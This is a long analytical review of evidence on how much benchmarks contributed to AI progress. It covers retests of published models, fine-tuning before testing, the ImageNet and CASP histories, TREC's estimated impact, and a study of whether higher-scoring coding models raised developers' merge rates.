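Narang and colleagues ran a comparable test of the transformer in 2021. They rebuilt many proposed modifications in one codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did were minor changes or had first been developed in that codebase, which suggests that some gains depended on details of the original code.

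The transformer's advantage held up much better in a fair comparison. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both a transformer and an LSTM, the transformer needed about an eighth of the compute, even at small scale. Leaderboards therefore seem better at identifying an occasional large improvement than at ranking many small ones. They also helped researchers correct mistaken rankings, as when Melis and colleagues showed that the LSTM had been underrated by using one to beat the published records on the same tests.

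Equal conditions can still favour one method over another. *Never Train from Scratch* (2023) tests models that process long sequences, comparing those that start from random values with those first trained to reconstruct corrupted examples of the task's own data. The extra training stage gave large gains that additional compute could not explain. A retest that started every design from random values could therefore underrate the designs that benefit most from this stage.

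### Retests of reasoning models

In 2025 researchers found many of the same problems in work on mathematical reasoning. Several groups had taken a small model trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1 and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They often reported large gains on the AIME, an American mathematics exam with 30 questions.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) showed how unreliable such a small test is. One more correct answer adds 3.3 points. When the same model was run repeatedly with only the random seed changed, its scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Moving a model to another computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points.

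They then tested the models on the same hardware and software, using the best settings for each and averaging ten runs on each exam. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The Open-RS models showed no significant improvement in the retest, despite reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. FastCuRL improved on the 2024 exam but not significantly on the 2025 exam, which suggests that its developers had fitted it too closely to existing tests. Of the models trained from this starting point, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks.

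Training on worked solutions from larger models held up better. OpenThinker, a model trained this way, scored 30.5% on the 2024 exam and 26.0% on the 2025 exam, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from. Its successor, OpenThinker2, scored 53.0% and 41.0% on the same exams, but it scored 46.9% on OlympiadBench, another mathematics test, where OpenThinker had scored 55.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the successor's losses to its developers' choice of training data, because the losses occurred on benchmarks missing from the developers' announcement.

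### Training on the test task

Equal tuning cannot correct for differences in training data. Developers of language models choose their own data, and they can prepare a model for a kind of test without showing it the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2024). It includes adding question-and-answer examples to the training text and choosing text by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers don't consider it cheating, but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

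Training data can raise benchmark scores without looking much like the test. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, even the web documents ranked closest to benchmark questions had a similarity to them of only about 0.5, where 1 is the maximum. A search for copied test questions would therefore miss much of this data.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. They used two influential benchmarks, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that take several steps. To compare newer and older models at equal compute, they fitted

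$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

$A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. $c_e$ is the point on the logarithmic compute scale at which accuracy begins to exceed $r$, and $\alpha$ measures how much accuracy improves with more compute beyond that point. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at the same compute. $\varepsilon$ is the remaining random variation.

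The newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. In the regressions described earlier, a lead like this counts as algorithmic progress.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model, old and new, on the same task data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. This took very little compute compared with pretraining. The older models, some of which had scored no better than chance, improved greatly, while the newer ones gained much less. Afterwards, the newer models had no statistically significant lead on either benchmark.

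### Why fine-tuning separates the two explanations

The newer models might have led because they were generally better, for instance because of a better network design, or because their developers had prepared them more thoroughly for this kind of test. Fine-tuning every model on the same task data should remove the advantage from preparation, but a generally better model should still lead.

This reasoning assumes, first, that further practice eventually stops helping, so that models with different amounts of earlier preparation end up equally prepared, and second, that fine-tuning after pretraining has much the same effect as mixing task data into pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked the second assumption by fine-tuning only older models and comparing them with newer ones. Before the older models were fine-tuned, a classifier given each model's compute and GSM8K score could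 tell them from newer ones 73.9% of the time. After they were fine-tuned, its accuracy fell to 52.5%, barely better than guessing.

The researchers also changed the form of the questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this procedure. When the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D, newer models took a large lead, which disappeared after fine-tuning. On MMLU, the newer models' lead disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice questions without gaining much knowledge. Memorised test questions can't easily explain this pattern, because the questions stayed the same.

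The evidence is less complete on harder benchmarks. The next table gives the reduction in the newer models' lead after fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Reduction in the lead | Is the remaining lead significant? |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, science questions | Practically all | No |
| MuSR, reasoning | Practically all | No |
| BBH, reasoning | 40% | No |
| MATH Level 5, difficult mathematics | 33% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 19% | Yes |

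The researchers had not adapted their fine-tuning data to these tests. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the newer models' remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Better fine-tuning data might remove more of the gap, but the newer models could also have been better at difficult mathematics.

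Even the GSM8K result does not rule out some general improvement. A separate causal analysis estimated the lead unrelated to task training at zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points. A true lead of about 6 points, almost a third of the original 19, is still compatible with that estimate. For MMLU, the standard error was only 0.9 points, so a large general lead is much less likely.

The newer models also had an advantage that this comparison leaves out. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B at similar training compute, although it has about a ninth of the parameters and takes much less compute to run. Its developers trained it on far more text than the Chinchilla scaling law recommends for a model of that size. The law predicts that this would make it somewhat less accurate than a larger model trained on less text with the same compute, so the match suggests at least a modest improvement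 in methods or data.

A lead that disappears on retesting may still have reflected real ability. Fine-tuning an older model on 600,000 mathematics examples may teach it some mathematics in addition to the format of the test. A newer model that learned the same mathematics during pretraining would then lose its relative advantage, even though its ability was real and useful to anyone who did not want to fine-tune a model. The experiment shows what a modest amount of task data can supply, which doesn't fully settle whether the progress was real.

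Still, the result considerably reduces the progress attributable to better general methods. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the best accuracy at each level of compute before and after November 2023. Fine-tuning shrank the area between the two curves to about a sixth of its original size. They suspect that some supposedly high-quality training corpora work well for the same reason. The same may be true of the filtered corpora in Patel and Han's experiment.

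### Training every model before testing

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, then tested whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

Kendall's $\tau$ measures agreement between two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, two benchmarks put a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of model pairs in the same order. Average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it, which corresponds to a rise from about 76% of model pairs to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

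This agreement seems to reflect differences between the models that existed before fine-tuning, rather than fine-tuning having made the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models before fine-tuning by how well they predicted recent text from Wikipedia and other sources. For models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), this ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average $\tau$ of 0.78.

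After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, compared with 70% before. Models with more pretraining compute tended to score higher on this factor. This favours the compute explanation, because many of the individual models' apparent strengths shrank once all models had received the same preparation. But the models ranged from tiny to 14 billion parameters, so size was bound to account for much of the variation. Differences in method might matter more among models of similar size.

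The remedy depends on finding suitable practice data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on four sets of mathematics examples. Its score on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the set. They therefore devised a method that needs only one example with a known answer. The model first practises on that example with reinforcement learning. It then attempts the test questions repeatedly, without seeing the correct answers, and receives a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often.

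Training on the test questions could in principle inflate scores. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The models scored almost the same on both halves.

They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and to versions that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the original papers, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points. After the extra practice, the lead almost vanished, and the original model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. But DeepSeek's R1-Distill kept a consistent advantage. Like the models that did well in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, it had learned from a stronger model.

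The 27-point figure probably exaggerates the effect of unequal preparation, since it compares scores that different groups measured in their own ways. Most of the fine-tuned models owed their gains to reinforcement learning, and the original model then received some too, which may also explain why their lead disappeared. This training may have taught the original model the same reasoning skills, or taught it to use skills it already had. Either way, the result makes it doubtful that each published training recipe was a separate advance in reasoning.

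Equal preparation could also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a benchmark as a game between companies that can train their models for the test. With current benchmarks, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the companies choose, at least one could gain by changing only its own. If the organisers tune every model before testing, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. Organisers can only do this for models they can fine-tune, and Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers do not make fine-tuning easy.

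### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The best-known retest of image classifiers was much more favourable to benchmarks. Researchers had used the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets for years to choose their designs, so the designs might have suited only those images. In 2019 Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for both benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a wide range of published models on them.

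Accuracy on the new test sets fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had only been fitting the old images ever more closely, later models should have lost most of their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that years of reusing the test sets had not caused the fall.

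Several other studies of image recognition, cited by Zhang and colleagues, also support Hardt's observation that ImageNet rankings usually hold elsewhere. This is good evidence that the ImageNet leaderboard identified better classifiers.

Recht and colleagues tested finished models on new images, keeping each model's existing tuning and network design. Musgrave and colleagues tested whether the ideas credited for the success of metric learning models were responsible for it. Their results are compatible because a leaderboard can rank whole systems correctly while people misunderstand why the best one won. A correct ranking is enough for someone choosing a model to use, but a researcher deciding which idea to develop needs to know why the model won.

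Unlike language models, most ImageNet classifiers also learned from the same training images, so their rankings mainly reflected differences in method. Fine-tuning language models on common data partly recreates this condition, which may be why their rankings then agree so much better.

### Whether higher scores mean more finished work

Even with rebuilt tests and equal fine-tuning, success is still measured with benchmark questions. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined whether a model's higher benchmark score made a difference in ordinary programming. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive cut off access for 19 days. Most affected developers switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

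The suspension is useful because the same developers lost a model and then regained it, whether they wanted to or not. Comparing users of different models is misleading because developers who choose a new model may be more skilled than others or give it harder tasks.

Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and did not use Fable 5. The outcome came from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Developers merge a pull request when they accept the change. Hua measured the share merged within seven days, using the model

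$$m_{it} = a_i + d_t + b_1\,\text{Before}_{it} + b_2\,\text{First}_{it} + b_3\,\text{Return}_{it} + e_{it}$$

$m_{it}$ is 1 if developer $i$ merged, within a week, a pull request opened on day $t$, and 0 otherwise. $a_i$ accounts for lasting differences between developers, and $d_t$ for anything that affected everyone on the same day. Before, First and Return apply only to the Fable 5 users and mark the periods before its release, during its first three days and after its return. Each coefficient $b$ compares a period with the suspension, and $e_{it}$ is the remaining variation. The effect of access to Fable 5 is the average of $b_2$ and $b_3$.

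The estimated effect of access on the merge rate was +1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the study found no significant effect. Hua also followed 1,208 developers who switched models during five ordinary Claude upgrades in 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2), although the new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro in the upgrades where Anthropic had published both scores.

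The main weakness is that the merge rate had little room to rise. The Fable 5 users merged between 90.5% and 94.6% of their pull requests in every period. With about 8% unmerged, the interval does not rule out an increase of 4.3 points, which would cut the unmerged share roughly in half. Hua also looked at measures with more room to improve, including merges within an hour and the number of merged pull requests per week. Neither increased significantly. But the interval for the weekly number runs from −4.9% to +10.2%, so the upgrades could still have made developers noticeably more productive.

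Merging is also a weak sign of quality in this sample. Among the pull requests that Hua examined in detail, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A stronger model might have written better code, saved time or needed less supervision without changing whether its user accepted the result.

The sample is also unusual, because Hua's main analysis relied on the roughly 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests that name the model in their description. After Fable 5 returned, its former users named it in 27% of their pull requests in the sample, which dilutes any effect of access. Adjusting for actual use gives an estimated gain of 2.7 points per pull request, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

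Hua suggests that developers mostly gave the models tasks that older models could already do. If so, Fable 5 may have been better at the difficult problems in SWE-Bench Pro, and the benchmark may have ranked the two models correctly. The study's title claims somewhat more than its data establish. Its evidence is strongest against the assumption that a ten-point gain on a benchmark will soon produce a similar improvement in everyday work.

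### Benchmarks as selectors and as measures

A leaderboard is most reliable for choosing between methods when the competitors use the same training data and their scores differ widely. Many published records met neither condition. If benchmarks sped up progress by helping researchers choose, most of that benefit probably came from a few large discoveries, such as the advantage of deep networks on ImageNet. The many records set by small margins contributed much less than they seemed to, and may have led researchers to spend time on ideas that did not work.

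Rankings show the direction of progress more reliably than scores show its amount. This is a problem for the statistical decompositions, which count gains from preparing for a test as better methods. The benchmark did cause these gains, since developers chose the data with the test in mind, but the gains are in the tested skill, which may be much narrower than the general progress people want to explain.

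## Comparisons across fields, datasets and dates

If benchmarks caused much of the progress in AI, breakthroughs should have come soon after good benchmarks appeared, and mainly in the fields that had them. Comparing dates and fields gives a rough test of this. There are few cases, but some help distinguish between causes that usually occur together.

### Old algorithms and new datasets

In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued on the website Edge that a shortage of good datasets had held AI back more than a shortage of algorithms. His essay, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, lists six of the most publicised advances of the previous thirty years. For each advance, he counted how many years earlier the key algorithm had been proposed and how many years earlier the key dataset had become available.

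| Advance | Algorithm | Age | Dataset | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 years | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | Under 1 year |
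| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 years | 8.6 million documents, including Wikipedia | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 years | ImageNet | 4 years |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games | 2 years |

The algorithms behind the breakthroughs were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross suggested that such algorithms often lie unused in the literature until someone builds a large, high-quality dataset.

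Much of the contrast comes from how he chose the dates. He dated each algorithm from the first proposal of its general type, but often dated the dataset from its latest version. Google gathered its text in the same year as its result, so the short gap mostly reflects a company collecting data for its own system. He counted Watson's documents as one year old because IBM had recently updated them, although Wikipedia was then about ten years old. If he had also dated GoogLeNet's algorithm by its latest version, the design Google actually used, it would have counted as new.

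Datasets used in breakthroughs would look recent even if they made no difference, because researchers replace their benchmarks every few years and a breakthrough in any year is likely to involve a new one. Wissner-Gross also began with the successes, so his list omits large datasets that led to no breakthrough. A fairer test would start from datasets and count how many breakthroughs followed. He also left out computing power, which grew throughout these years and determined how large a dataset anyone could use.

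The six datasets served different purposes. ImageNet provided both training data and a contest. The Atari collection was closer to a pure benchmark, since it provided games and scores, and the program generated its own experience by playing. Google trained its translation system on private text, while NIST ran the public contest that compared such systems. Deep Blue and Watson consulted their collections during play and demonstrated their ability in matches against people. At most, the list suggests that breakthroughs need suitable data. It provides little evidence about whether they also need a shared test.

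### What came together in ImageNet

In the best-known case, a large labelled dataset, a public contest and cheap graphics processors became available within a few years of each other. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes where each came from.

Fei-Fei Li's team built ImageNet by labelling 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. Li had earlier built Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 images that other researchers adopted as a benchmark, and had noticed that programs did better with more varied training data. Building ImageNet with student labour would have taken over 18 years, but the team finished it in two using Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. ImageNet gave large networks enough examples to learn from.

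When Li presented ImageNet in 2009, the conference gave it only a poster, and few people noticed. To attract interest, she turned a smaller version of the dataset into a competition, which gave entrants a common test and an audience. Eleven teams entered in 2010.

Nvidia opened its graphics processors to general programming in 2006, with scientific users in mind rather than AI researchers. AlexNet's designers used two of these gaming chips to train their network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could.

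The first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, allow a limited comparison. Researchers had the images and the competition, but the winners used support vector machines, an older method. The 2010 winner was only slightly better than existing work, and the 2011 winner barely improved on it. Fei-Fei Li began to wonder whether the project had failed. The dataset and the contest were not enough by themselves, and neither were neural networks, which had done poorly on large, complex images in the 1990s, when researchers lacked both the chips and the data.

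Nobody observed the most important case here, a large network trained on ImageNet with graphics processors but without a contest. A similar case comes from speech recognition, where Geoffrey Hinton's group trained a neural network on Nvidia's chips in 2009 and got surprisingly good results. Hinton told a conference of a thousand researchers to buy the chips. The move to large networks had therefore begun before AlexNet, though speech researchers also had shared tests.

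Li later said that three elements came together in 2012: neural networks, big data and GPU computing. She did not mention the contest, but it may have affected how quickly people reacted. The winners' lead of ten percentage points was hard to dismiss because every entry was tested on the same images, and within months Google had paid $44 million for the company the winners set up. A paper reporting the same accuracy on a private test might have persuaded fewer people, or taken longer to persuade them.

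One event cannot settle how to divide the credit for a gain among its possible causes. If the 2012 gain required the network, the data and the chips, and nothing else, the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit and the contest none. If the gain also required the contest, each of the four gets a quarter. Both assumptions fit what happened in 2012 equally well. Donoho's counterfactual about AlexNet doesn't help choose between them, because it replaces the network and keeps the contest.

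### Protein folding under an unchanged contest

These causes are easier to separate in protein structure prediction, because its contest, CASP, was already 24 years old when fast progress began. The task is to work out a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were among the contest's assessors in 2020, review its history in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*.

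By the early 1990s, researchers were reporting rapid advances in predicting protein structures, but some already knew the structures they claimed to predict. John Moult and others therefore organised a blind test, CASP, in 1994, and have repeated it every two years. Laboratories supply proteins whose structures they have not released, and the assessors do not know which team made which prediction. In the first round, predictions for the hardest proteins were essentially random, which showed that the field had advanced less than researchers had believed.

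Since the third round, the main score has been

$$\text{GDT-TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of the protein's building blocks that lie within $d$ ångströms of their true position after the assessors superimpose the predicted and true structures. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. A score of about 20 is close to random, 50 means that the overall shape is right, and models above 95 are as accurate as those built from experiments.

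Progress was limited until 2002 and then largely stopped until 2016. In 2018 the best scores on hard proteins rose from around 40 to over 60. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 across all proteins. It usually scored above 80 even on the hardest ones, where the next-best models scored below 60.

*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that the organisers choose proteins that challenge current methods, so the scores from the slow years may hide some improvement. But this choice can hardly explain 14 years of flat scores followed by a jump of this size.

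The blind test, the two-year schedule and the main score were the same before and after the leap, so the contest alone cannot explain why progress sped up, but the methods had changed. Researchers had long tried to infer which parts of a protein touch from mutations that occur together in related proteins. Around 2010 they found a much better way to separate direct contacts from indirect links, and in 2017 they showed that neural networks could use the same information to estimate distances. Several leading groups used such networks in 2018. AlphaFold2 was then trained as a single system to go from sequence to final structure, and it used attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, which came from language research.

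Data and computing power had grown as well. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* reports that the first AlphaFold was trained on 29,427 structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured protein structures. Laboratories had filled that archive over decades, at a public cost of many billions of dollars. CASP supplied a test but not most of the training data, whereas ImageNet supplied both.

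*OpenProteinSet* retrained AlphaFold2 on 44 Nvidia A100 processors. The retrained model scored 73.8 on 90 protein domains from the 2022 contest, against 74.6 for the original. The replication was not fully independent, because the original model generated some of the training data. A well-funded university could have afforded a cluster of that size by 2020, which suggests that DeepMind's lead did not come from computing power alone.

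One argument for benchmarks is that CASP helped the new methods spread. After DeepMind's first win in 2018, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi proposed the end-to-end training that later became an important part of AlphaFold2. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, about half of the teams in 2020 mentioned deep learning in their summaries, and the field as a whole had improved.

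The blind test also made a surprising result believable. One assessor suspected that the leading group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues then offered data on a protein whose structure they had failed to solve for almost a decade, and AlphaFold2's model let them solve it easily. Without a trusted test, other researchers might have taken years to accept the claim. Koch and Peterson credit DARPA's speech contests with the same role. In this role, a test affects how fast people adopt a method more than whether anyone invents it.

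Benchmarks in other fields may also have contributed to the leap in CASP results. Convolutional networks and attention had performed well on shared image and translation tests before biologists used them.

### RNA in the same contest

A comparison within CASP points more clearly to data. In 2022 the organisers added RNA, another large molecule that folds into complex shapes, hoping that deep learning would work as well as it had for proteins. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2024 round, which had 42 RNA targets. Predictions for single proteins were about as accurate as experimental error allows. Almost all RNA predictions were poor unless a related structure was already known. Deep learning did no better than traditional methods for RNA, and overall RNA accuracy had not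 visibly improved since 2022.

The same organisers ran the contests for proteins and RNA, and participants in both could draw on the same advances in deep learning. RNA had also had a separate series of prediction challenges, RNA-Puzzles, for years. A contest and modern methods were clearly not enough to make RNA predictions as accurate as protein predictions. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason for the gap is that the public archive contains far fewer RNA structures to learn from. RNA may also be harder to predict because its parts interact differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

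Similarly, predictions of how antibodies bind to their targets are less accurate than those for other protein complexes, probably because the two did not evolve together and so lack the matching mutations that the programs rely on.

### How companies responded to AlexNet

If ImageNet's main effect was to attract attention and money, it should have changed who did AI research. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019, comparing ten AI conferences with 47 in other areas, such as software engineering and mobile computing.

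Their method, a generalised synthetic control, builds an estimate of what the AI conferences would have looked like without the events of 2012. The model is

$$Y_{it} = \theta_{it}\,\delta_{it} + \beta x_{it} + \lambda_i f_t + \alpha_i + \eta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is the number of papers from one group, such as large technology companies, at conference $i$ in year $t$. $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for AI conferences from 2012 on and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_{it}$ is the effect being estimated. $x_{it}$ is the conference's total number of papers. $\alpha_i$ covers lasting differences between conferences, $\eta_t$ covers what changed for all of them in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is random variation. $f_t$ stands for hidden trends, and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly conference $i$ follows them. The method estimates the trends from the other conferences, uses the years before 2012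 to measure how closely each AI conference followed them, and projects that relationship forward.

| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

The gain for technology companies is large, since they averaged only 23 papers per conference across the whole sample. Two checks support this finding. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they applied the same method to software engineering conferences, or when they pretended that the shock had come in 2009.

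These checks make it likely that something specific to AI drew in companies after 2012, but they cannot show that it was the contest. Ahmed and Wahed use the contest to date the shock, which they describe as the unexpected success of deep learning on graphics processors. They mainly want to show that unequal access to compute changed who publishes. The estimated effect was also small until 2014 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019, so much of it may reflect later events, such as better chips and new commercial uses. A placebo test on software engineering would not detect these later events, because they barely affected that field.

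The control group could also exaggerate the effect. If companies moved researchers into AI from other areas, those companies would have published less at the other conferences, making the projection for AI too low. Because the model adjusts for the total number of papers, its results are more about who wrote the papers than how much the field produced. The study makes it plausible that a famous result can attract money and computing power, but it doesn't measure how much a contest adds to that result's fame.

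Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had published at leading machine learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. The leaderboard may have settled which method was better, but scientists who were already successful, or belonged to established teams, were slower to change topics. After the shift to deep learning, those who stayed closer to their earlier work published more papers, but their work had less impact. Like Ahmed and Wahed, Bao and colleagues study the response to deep learning as a whole.

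### Which benchmarks researchers use, and who sets the records

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) used records from the website Papers With Code to measure how far research on each task was concentrated on a few datasets. Its measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when papers use all the datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. The coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020 after adjustment for the size and age of each task's research community, and the median task reached 0.60. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

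If concentrating on shared tests speeds up a field, the most concentrated areas should have advanced fastest. The study did not measure progress, but it found that concentration rose less in language processing than elsewhere, and that researchers there created more of their own datasets. Yet *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) cites Stanford University's 2021 AI Index report, which found that gains on vision benchmarks were flattening while language models were outpacing the available tests. This comparison is crude and counts only slightly against the idea, because language researchers also had the transformer and huge amounts of text, and the size of the difference in concentration depended on the statistical model.

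Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, linked about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to the researchers behind them to see who sets records. Communities that combined universities with companies, spanned several institutions and kept returning to a benchmark were more likely to improve the record. Persistent groups have more chances to do so, and companies may bring more computing power. Every group in the sample was competing on a benchmark, so the finding is about which competitors win and doesn't compare them with researchers who worked without benchmarks.

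Citation counts also show which tests researchers used, but not how much slower their work would have been without them. *What is SemEval evaluating?* (2020) examines a long-running series of language contests and treats citations of the papers describing its tasks as proof of their scientific impact. In 2019, sentiment analysis tasks received 2,847 citations from outside the series, or 41% of the total, while machine translation received 84, or 1%. But machine translation was improving quickly at the time, and its researchers mostly used other contests.

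*A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) estimates the impact of research topics, including deep learning, by comparing changes in citations with those of a control group. It does not estimate the impact of benchmarks.

### Progress without a dedicated benchmark

A field that advanced quickly without a shared test would be strong evidence against the strong benchmark explanation. Clear examples are hard to find because nearly every part of machine learning now has shared tests, but two fields come close.

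Image generation progressed from crude pictures to convincing ones, evidently without needing a benchmark designed for it. Koch and colleagues found that only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset made for that purpose. Researchers mostly borrowed datasets from other tasks, such as object recognition. They shared these borrowed datasets, however, so they still had some common tests.

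The other is web search. In 1992 NIST launched the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly contest in finding relevant documents. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said that TREC had revitalised research on information retrieval, but that it mattered less for web search from the early 2000s on because its collections had not kept up in size with those of search companies. Web search still kept improving. The companies could learn from real queries and users, and they had the ideas and researchers that TREC had already produced. As with BP's oil wells, private feedback seems to have replaced a public benchmark, at least once the field was established.

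### An attempt to estimate one benchmark's effect

Varian's comments come from *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), which also comes closest to directly estimating how much a benchmark contributed. The study compares what happened with what would have happened if nobody had created TREC. No comparable estimate seems to exist for ImageNet or any other major machine learning benchmark.

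Before TREC, the most widely used large test collection had about 12,000 documents. TREC's first collection had about 750,000, along with queries and judgements of which documents were relevant. One research group later ran each year's version of its search system on the original 1992 collection and found that its results had improved by 20% to 25% a year on average. The system did improve while TREC was running, but this comparison does not show how much of the improvement TREC caused.

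Rowe and colleagues surveyed researchers to estimate how much of the improvement in web search was due to TREC. On average, respondents thought that web users could find what they needed about twice as fast in 2009 as in 1999, and attributed 32% of the improvement to TREC. From these answers, Rowe and colleagues calculated that American internet users would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching over the decade without TREC. They also estimated the benefits to research organisations at $153 million, against costs of about $30 million.

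The 32% estimate shows that even people who valued a benchmark highly may credit it with a minority of the progress. But it is an average of opinions, so it has the same weakness as the historical testimony. Nearly all of the 93 American respondents had used TREC's test collections, and 77 had attended its workshops. NIST, which runs the contest, commissioned the study. The estimate also covers the years when, according to Varian, TREC had less influence on web search, though its earlier ideas may have taken time to reach products.

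It is also uncertain what would have happened without TREC. Rowe and colleagues argue that no other organisation was working to provide large shared collections in the early 1990s. That makes a quick replacement unlikely, but search companies later built far larger collections for themselves. If they would have found some of the same methods a few years later, part of the 32% is improvement that TREC only brought forward, and the lasting gain was smaller.

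## Why the effect of benchmarks resists a counterfactual

The researchers who credited TREC with 32% of the improvement in web search each had to decide what would have happened without it. Some may have imagined search companies with no test collections, and others may have imagined companies that built their own. Arguments about benchmarks and compute have the same ambiguity, because people who agree about what happened may be comparing it with different alternatives.

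### Three imagined worlds

At least three alternatives to the actual history are common in these arguments:

| World | Researchers measure performance | Groups share tests | Compute keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No quantitative testing | No | No | Yes |
| Private tests only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frozen compute | Yes | Yes | No |

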